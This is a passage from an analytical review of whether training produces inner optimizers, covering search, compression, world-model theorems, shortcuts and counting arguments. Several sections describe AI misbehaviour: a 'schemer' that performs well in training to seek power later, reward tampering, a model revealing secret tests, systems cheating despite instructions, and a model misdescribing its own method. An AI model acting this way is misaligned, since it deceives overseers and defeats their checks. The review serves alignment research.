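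Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* identifies another difference between evolution and AI training. Pope is arguing against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, but the point also matters here. In evolution, each inner learning process starts from scratch, runs for billions of steps before the outer process takes one, and then disappears. Developers don't train AI systems by selecting among whole learning processes in this way.

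Human brains are good evidence that a process without foresight, such as evolution, can produce planners. They are much weaker evidence of how often gradient descent will produce them, because gradient descent differs from evolution.

### Can training reach a search procedure?

The toy model assumes that training finds the best value of *x*, but Hubinger and colleagues doubted that it always could. Half of a search procedure may be useless, as with parity, so small improvements might never lead to a whole one.

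This difficulty doesn't appear when *f*(*x*) = *x*², because the first bit of search uses only one of the 10,000 bits available. Suppose instead that training has to use 5,000 bits before the search procedure works at all, so that *f*(*x*) = 5,000 + *x*² for any *x* above zero. The best *x* is then zero for up to 141 instances and jumps to about 71 at 142 instances. Gradient descent might not make this jump even with more instances.

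Hubinger and colleagues' other main reservation was about running time. A stored route through a maze has a long description, but the network can look up the next turn immediately. A path-finding algorithm has a short description but may have to examine much of the maze before choosing a turn. They therefore expected a preference for short descriptions to favour inner optimizers, and a preference for fast computation to favour heuristics worked out during training.

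They speculated about the extreme case using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. They conjectured that the circuit that solves a problem with the fewest gates, or the fewest in sequence, can't be an inner optimizer.

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* returns to this question and argues that search could be the most efficient solution when tasks are very diverse. Suppose a circuit has to classify images using a different set of training examples each time. A table of answers has to grow with every new task, but one learning procedure can handle them all, so with enough tasks the procedure should need fewer gates.

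A commenter objected that a circuit could have the right policy built in, which would be faster than searching for it. Hubinger replied that it seems hard to do better than gradient descent when the task is to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a lookup table would not work for an unlimited range of inputs, but still expected good heuristics that solve the problem directly to be faster than learning.

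Hubinger and colleagues also expected the network's design to affect whether training produces an inner optimizer. Memory would favour one, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a search. The Sokoban network has this kind of memory. A hand-written search, like KataGo's, would reduce the benefit of learning another one.

### Networks have a fixed computing budget

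*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) developed the point about running time into an objection to the compression argument. The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. It doesn't account for how long the program takes to run.

Vendrov's extreme example of a short but slow program is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but ten different items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them takes millions of shuffles on average. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov suspects that this habit makes search seem like a more natural solution for a neural network than it is.

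Gradient descent works under different constraints. Vendrov describes a typical network as having at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within those limits. A network that runs a search has to use some of its computation on options it will reject, when it could have used that computation to run a better policy directly. On this view, training may well produce a diffuse collection of heuristics.

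A computing limit also changes the toy model by making search much less helpful. Suppose a network can do at most 5 bits of optimization per instance, about the same as picking the best of 32 options. In the original example, *x* then stays at 5 for any *N* above 10. With 1,000 instances, the total is about 15 bits, compared with 10 without search and 100 with unlimited computing time.

Vendrov grants several exceptions. Gradient descent might still produce control systems, which pursue a goal without comparing options. A thermostat, for example, compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference. Search might also emerge in settings with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where a network loses little by searching. The Sokoban levels are similar, since their layouts vary and simple rules often fail. Evolution did favour compact descriptions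 because of the limits of the genome, and future training methods might have a comparable bottleneck, for example if developers trained one network across many computers with slow connections.

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of simplicity training favours. In the comments on Vendrov's post, one reader argued that behaviours with short descriptions correspond to more settings of the parameters, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm (a mathematical measure of size), and that these needn't have short descriptions. For example, the behaviour of a model consisting of a single large matrix generally has no shorter description than the matrix itself.

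### General-purpose search

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that Vendrov understood search too narrowly, as evaluating candidates and returning the best. Wentworth defines it as any general method that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. Listing actions and checking their consequences is one such method, but a very inefficient one.

More efficient search methods use heuristics to avoid most of the work. Heuristics usually work only for particular kinds of problem, but Wentworth argues that a search procedure can still be general because there are general methods for producing heuristics. One such method is to ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version and use the answer as a guide.

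In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and no route can be shorter. Suppose the searcher has already found a route of 12 metres. If another path has covered 9 metres and is still 5 metres from the exit in a straight line, the whole route must be at least 14 metres, so the searcher can abandon it. The same heuristic works for any destination in the maze. Wentworth argues that heuristics often depend on the environment much more than on the goal, so a network could learn them once and use them for many goals.

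Wentworth also argues that search is recursive. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can solve both. A network that reuses one procedure needs less machinery than one with a separate procedure for each subproblem, so a preference for compact solutions should favour a search that can switch goals.

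Vendrov found the reply largely persuasive and added it to the post's list of caveats. But he thought the recursive argument applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same parameters repeatedly. A transformer runs each layer only once to produce a token, so it would need a separate copy of the procedure for each level of recursion. Written reasoning partly removes this limit, as it did for the automata.

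The two definitions also lead to different predictions about what researchers should find in a network. Vendrov notes that people may consider only a few dozen possibilities when they solve a hard problem, and calls this "not very search-like". By Wentworth's definition, the same people are searching, because they can find plans for a wide range of goals. Wentworth's argument therefore supports expecting general problem-solving ability, but a network could have that ability while doing little of the explicit comparison between candidates that defines an inner optimizer here. *Searching for Search* argues that researchers don't yet know what "search" is, because the possible algorithms are far more varied than the familiar examples.

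### What broad competence implies

The arguments so far concern which solution training is likely to find. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any sufficiently competent agent, whatever its design or training, must contain a world model, which it could use to plan.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent has at least two actions, observes the full state, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

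A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charging station, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the failure rate.

Let *P* now stand for the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem guarantees that someone who can only observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate *P*′ that satisfies

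|*P*′ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 can also reveal an accurate model, but it has to meet that lower standard on much deeper goals, with a depth of 901 needed to guarantee the same 0.07 limit.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. Over ten attempts, the agent can aim for the door to open at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and each option requires a different first move. When *r* is 6, a perfect agent chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance of success. When *r* is 7, it chooses "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. This switch shows that the door opens about 70% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

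The guarantee is weak for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without learning much about unlikely outcomes.

It also doesn't apply to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Suppose one action reaches the desired state 90% of the time and another 20%. The agent chooses the first, but would also choose it if the figures were 60% and 50%.

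Real agents are unlikely to satisfy the main assumption, because they usually fail completely at some goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a version of this for imperfect agents that always make the same choice in a given state for a given goal. For any fixed standard, such an agent falls below it on some goal, possibly a very deep one. They therefore test an agent on goals that depend on a single transition, and their guarantee covers only that part of its world model. For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, their bound is about 0.08 at depth 11 and 0.04 at depth 101. Greater depth alone can't bring it below 0.03, because part of the bound depends only on *P* and the failure rate.

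Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model's average error still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. Good average performance may be enough in practice, although this environment was tiny.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the whole state, provided the failure rate is below one half. Another extension, for agents that don't choose at random, only requires goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

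The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals in the same environment. The Atari agents had trained for only one goal per game, so their weak world models don't conflict with it.

### A world model without a search

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, or whether the agent plans with it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a world model from a planner, which uses the model's predictions to choose actions that serve an objective. An inner optimizer needs a planner as well as a world model.

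The theorem depends only on which actions the agent chooses, so it can't be used to detect that part. A table could list the best action for every history and goal up to some length. Someone could recover the environment's probabilities from this table just as well as from an agent that plans, although using the table only requires looking up answers. Whoever filled it in had to do the optimization beforehand. In the toy model's terms, all of the optimization happened in training and *x* is zero.

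A table like this is impossible for most environments. As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a competent agent of realistic size would have to calculate many of its answers. This revives a form of the compression argument, but the calculation doesn't have to be a search. In the door example, an agent that knows the probability is 0.7 can work out the most likely number of openings directly and compare it with *r*. Cifuentes gives an even simpler case for environments the agent can't fully observe. For the goals used in that proof, an agent can do as well as possible by calculating which option is more likely, making the matching first move and then moving at random.

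## What do the narrow cases show about the inner-optimizer argument?

The shortcuts that networks learned in Atari games, Go and photographs suggest an objection to the inner-optimizer argument. Developers trained these systems heavily, and the networks still learned narrow methods when a more general one would often have satisfied the objective. Searching over plans is itself a general method, and probably harder to learn than tracking the ball in Pong. If heavy training often fails to produce even modest general skills, then heavy training is a poor reason to expect a network to compare plans against an objective of its own.

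This objection conflates two meanings of "optimization pressure", the amount of training and how much a better method would improve the score. An agent can train for 200 million frames and still have almost nothing to gain by changing its method. In most of the narrow cases, there was a lot of training, but a better method would have improved the score only a little.

### Which failures count?

Pong agents earned almost the same points by copying the opponent's paddle as by following the ball, so they had no incentive to follow the ball. A tie like this doesn't show what training does when a general method scores better. It is also weak evidence against the compression argument, which depends on which solution training produces when several score equally well, because copying a paddle has a very short description and a preference for short descriptions would favour it too.

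Cases where the objective rewarded the wrong thing don't support the sceptic either. The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals scored higher on its unbalanced data than a network that judged only the lungs would have, so training found the solution the objective favoured.

Missed cases are stronger evidence, because training failed to find a solution that would have scored better. In most of them, however, the improvement would have been small. The agents that headed for the corner of the maze missed at most about 10% of the available reward, and KataGo seldom loses a self-play game by misjudging a ring. These failures show only that training can miss a small gain.

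In the parity experiment, when half of the examples contradicted the shortcut, learning the general rule would have raised accuracy from chance to 100%, yet the two-layer network failed to learn it in all 30 runs. Search may be similarly hard to learn, so this is probably the sceptic's most relevant evidence. But it comes from tiny networks, and the same network succeeded every time with smaller numbers.

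The way Llama3-8B does arithmetic counts against the compression argument in particular. The model learned thousands of separate heuristics, even though the school method of adding and carrying presumably has a much shorter description. If training strongly favored short descriptions, the model should have learned the school method, unless it had too few layers to run it.

Even the cases where training found a general solution only partly support the inner-optimizer argument. Transformers trained on enough tasks learned to approximate ridge regression, which is a general method, but a fixed formula can calculate it without comparing candidate solutions. Training on more varied tasks can therefore make a network more general without making it an inner optimizer.

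### One rule for many levels

In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, training divides its optimization among *N* instances that each need their own policy. A shortcut is a single policy that many instances share, so there can be far fewer distinct tasks than levels.

The model needs only a small change to allow for this. Suppose that the most widely useful policy works in a share *p* of the instances, and that training aims for the highest average. Tuning then does most good if all of it goes into that policy, and the average optimization per instance is

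*p*(*P* − *f*(*x*)) + *x*.

As before, *P* is the total optimization available, *x* is the optimization the network does itself, and *f*(*x*) is the optimization training uses to produce that ability. This formula equals the original when *p* is 1/*N*, so 1/*p* acts as the effective number of distinct tasks.

In the earlier example, where *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000, the best *x* is 1/(2*p*), up to a maximum of 100. If 1,000 levels each need their own policy, the best *x* is 100 bits. If "go right" works in 990 of them, the effective number of tasks falls to about 1.01 and the best *x* falls to about half a bit. Even a rule that works in only half of the levels reduces the effective number of tasks to 2 and the best *x* to 1 bit.

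This version assumes that extra tuning always helps, but a rule as simple as "go right" soon becomes as good as it can be. Further training can then improve performance on the exceptions, though by then they account for only 1% of the reward.

The effective number of tasks can also differ between parts of an agent's behaviour. In CoinRun, it was large for running and jumping because the layouts varied, but only 1 for choosing a destination.

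This makes the theory more precise but also harder to disprove. Its defenders could say that the effective number of tasks must have been small whenever training produces a shortcut, and large whenever it produces planning. To make a real prediction, they would have to estimate *p* before training, for example by measuring how well simple hand-written rules score. In Sokoban, we can check before training that pushing each box to the nearest target often fails.

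### Replies to the sceptic

The planning networks emerged in roughly the conditions the theory predicts. The Sokoban network trained on a huge variety of levels, had memory and had no hand-written search. Leela's policy network, which looks ahead in tactical puzzles, also had to handle very varied positions. However, researchers looked for planning in these games because the games obviously require it, so the match is weaker evidence about tasks where planning would help but simpler methods might also do well.

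The record of shortcuts is skewed too, since researchers look for failures and a surprising failure is easier to publish than another network that works as intended. The SpuriVerse test, for example, was built from questions that a model had already got wrong. But most Atari agents did worse across a wide range of altered games, not just a few chosen ones. Despite the skew, a few good examples are enough to show that heavy training doesn't guarantee a general solution. But to show that inner optimizers are unlikely, the sceptic would need to know how often training finds one when search would help.

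Another reply is that the theory was mainly about more capable systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) separates the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. Hubinger thinks training a model only to predict text produces a predictor rather than an agent, and puts the chance that scaled-up pretraining alone causes a catastrophe at 1–5%, down from an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

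The greater worry is reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long time, such as running a company. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would produce coherent agents with long-term goals, while smaller amounts mostly bring out a character the pretrained model could already imitate. According to Hubinger, developers had done little such long-term training as of November 2025.

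If this is right, shortcuts in Pong or on short puzzles are weak evidence about the systems that matter most, and so is planning in Sokoban. The theory then loses some of its support as well as some of the evidence against it. Hubinger's description of current training may also be out of date, because models now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2025.

### What does training favour?

Wentworth (2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search?* that compactness and variety together favour search. Varied problems require general ability, and compactness favours getting it from a few reusable parts instead of many specialised ones. One reader added, and Wentworth agreed, that the real world often presents situations an agent has never met, which favours generality directly when failure is fatal. Shortcuts in single-goal games don't contradict this view, because a compact rule was enough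 in those games.

Vendrov, who wrote *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, objected in the comments that if training favoured compact policies, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, performance dropped dramatically once models were cut to roughly half their size. Another commenter replied that the changes a network can tolerate may involve combinations of parameters, so that no single parameter can be safely deleted. The failure to shrink models this far is some evidence against extreme compactness, but it is inconclusive.

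Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, tried to compare compactness with running time for one kind of inner optimizer, a "schemer" that performs well in training so that it can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, so its goal could be simpler than that of a model with the goal its designers intended. But a schemer also has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. If this takes ten of the 10,000 steps that a network can do in sequence, the extra reasoning uses 0.1% of the steps, while Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters.

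On these figures, the disadvantage of the reasoning seems to outweigh the saving. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and adds that both differences may be too small to affect the outcome of training. The cheese mazes make that doubt more plausible, because ordinary training didn't remove a rule that lost the agents a larger share of their reward.

### Heuristics and goals

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that reinforcement learning makes a system want reward. Turner thinks reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not include any thought of reward. Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Listing the trains instead of stating a rule is an example of the first. In an Anthropic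 experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, because language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner's argument is also about what a system aims for, so it doesn't settle whether the system searches. For example, a network could search by comparing how close different plans would bring it to a coin, without representing reward.

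Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and doubt that trained systems will have a separate, well-defined goal. They expect these systems to have many heuristics, each active in certain situations, and people may describe these heuristics as a goal when the overall behaviour fits one. They mainly dispute the argument that training will probably produce a wrong goal because so many wrong goals are compatible with good performance in training.

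They point out that the same reasoning implies that networks should never generalise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 sums give wrong answers on the others, yet the network generalised. In another, researchers trained classifiers to do well on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These bad solutions lay close to the good one that ordinary training found, which was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

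These results show that counting possible solutions is a bad way to predict what training finds. But they mostly concern new examples of the same kind as the training data, and shortcuts can also work on such examples, as "go right" did on thousands of new CoinRun levels. Belrose and Pope also cite work in which better performance in training was associated with better performance on somewhat different tests, but that is compatible with large failures when a particular cue changes.

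A commenter on their essay used CoinRun to support them. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Other commenters answered that a sensible count gives more weight to simple solutions, which occupy more of the possible parameter settings. With this weighting, the argument no longer implies that networks fail to generalise. But the weighting doesn't guarantee that a network learns the intended goal, since a simpler one may fit the training data equally well.

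*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a geometry problem to show how much the result of a counting argument depends on the method of counting. Suppose someone draws a random line across a circle, from edge to edge. The chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if they choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if they choose the line's midpoint at random. There is no single right answer without knowing how they drew the line. In the comments, the essay's author accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works. The same caution applies to expecting heuristics just because they can be combined in so many ways.

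### Shortcuts in the goal

Even if the pull towards shortcuts makes inner optimizers less likely, it may also make any that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy, meaning a goal that correlated with the objective during training but differs from it. These two effects can nearly cancel out, as some invented figures show. If 20% of systems become inner optimizers and half of those pursue a proxy, 10% of all systems have a proxy goal. If a stronger pull towards shortcuts halves the share of inner optimizers to 10% but raises the share of those pursuing a proxy to 90%, 9% of all systems still have a proxy goal.

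Hubinger and colleagues argue that proxies are useful because they reduce the computation needed to choose an action. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later. A dislike of pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Training can likewise give a network useful proxies, leaving more computation for planning. Penalising slow computation could therefore discourage search but make proxies more likely where search still arises.

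Proxies may also be easier to reach in small steps. A cleaning robot that tries to sweep dusty floors as often as possible needs to predict how its actions affect sweeping. To aim for a clean house, it would also need to understand how sweeping affects cleanliness, and that knowledge is useful only once it can sweep. The two aims produce the same behaviour until the robot can scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

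A hand-written search might make a proxy goal less likely, because it lets designers specify the objective. But if the objective is a learned predictor of reward, it can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

### Searching in writing

The argument so far has been about what happens inside the network, but a reasoning model also writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. It can propose an approach, check it, reject it and try another. A 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on machine learning lists this written reasoning, usually called chain-of-thought, as a search method alongside Monte Carlo tree search.

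Reasoning models weaken the objection that networks have too little computing time for search. A network that performs 50 sequential steps per token can perform up to 500,000 while writing 10,000 tokens. This extra computation per answer also weakens the reason Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019 for expecting most networks to gain little from search.

The network and its text can therefore form an optimizer together even if each pass through the network uses only heuristics. One heuristic might generate possible rules for the eastbound trains, another might compare a rule with the examples, and a third might determine when to stop. Whether the combination counts as an inner optimizer depends partly on where its objective comes from. If a user asks for code that passes certain tests, the objective is in the prompt. But the criteria the model uses to judge which attempts are promising and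 when the task is finished come from training and can differ from the request.

Shortcuts and optimization can also occur together. A model that searches in writing can search skilfully and still settle on a narrow answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it found ways to reveal secret tests. People can read the written part of such a search, which makes it easier to study than the Sokoban network's activations. But the text may not be complete. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described a method of addition that it hadn't used.

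### Heuristics can do harm too

A system can be dangerous without searching. The pneumonia detector could mislead doctors without comparing any plans, and the CoinRun agents skilfully went to the wrong place whether or not they planned their route. More capable heuristics could cause more damage in the same way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that AI systems sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while mentioning those instructions in their written reasoning. This behaviour is a problem whatever process inside the network produces it.

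Vendrov suspects that, among equally capable systems, those that search are more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also allows that a sufficiently capable system could be lethal without search, for example by steering towards a goal as a thermostat does. Heuristics can be hard to predict too. KataGo played at a superhuman level for years before anyone noticed that it misjudged rings, and finding the flaw took another program trained for the purpose.

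Search doesn't automatically produce the feared behaviour either. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. This system searches and has an internal objective, but they argue that considering more plans would lead it to shortcuts that exploit flaws in the classifier, rather than to blackmailing the managers. For example, it could tell staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate.

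Hubinger and colleagues were unsure about this link themselves. Their underlying concern was a system that pushes the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search is enough to make such a system likely, but noted that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.
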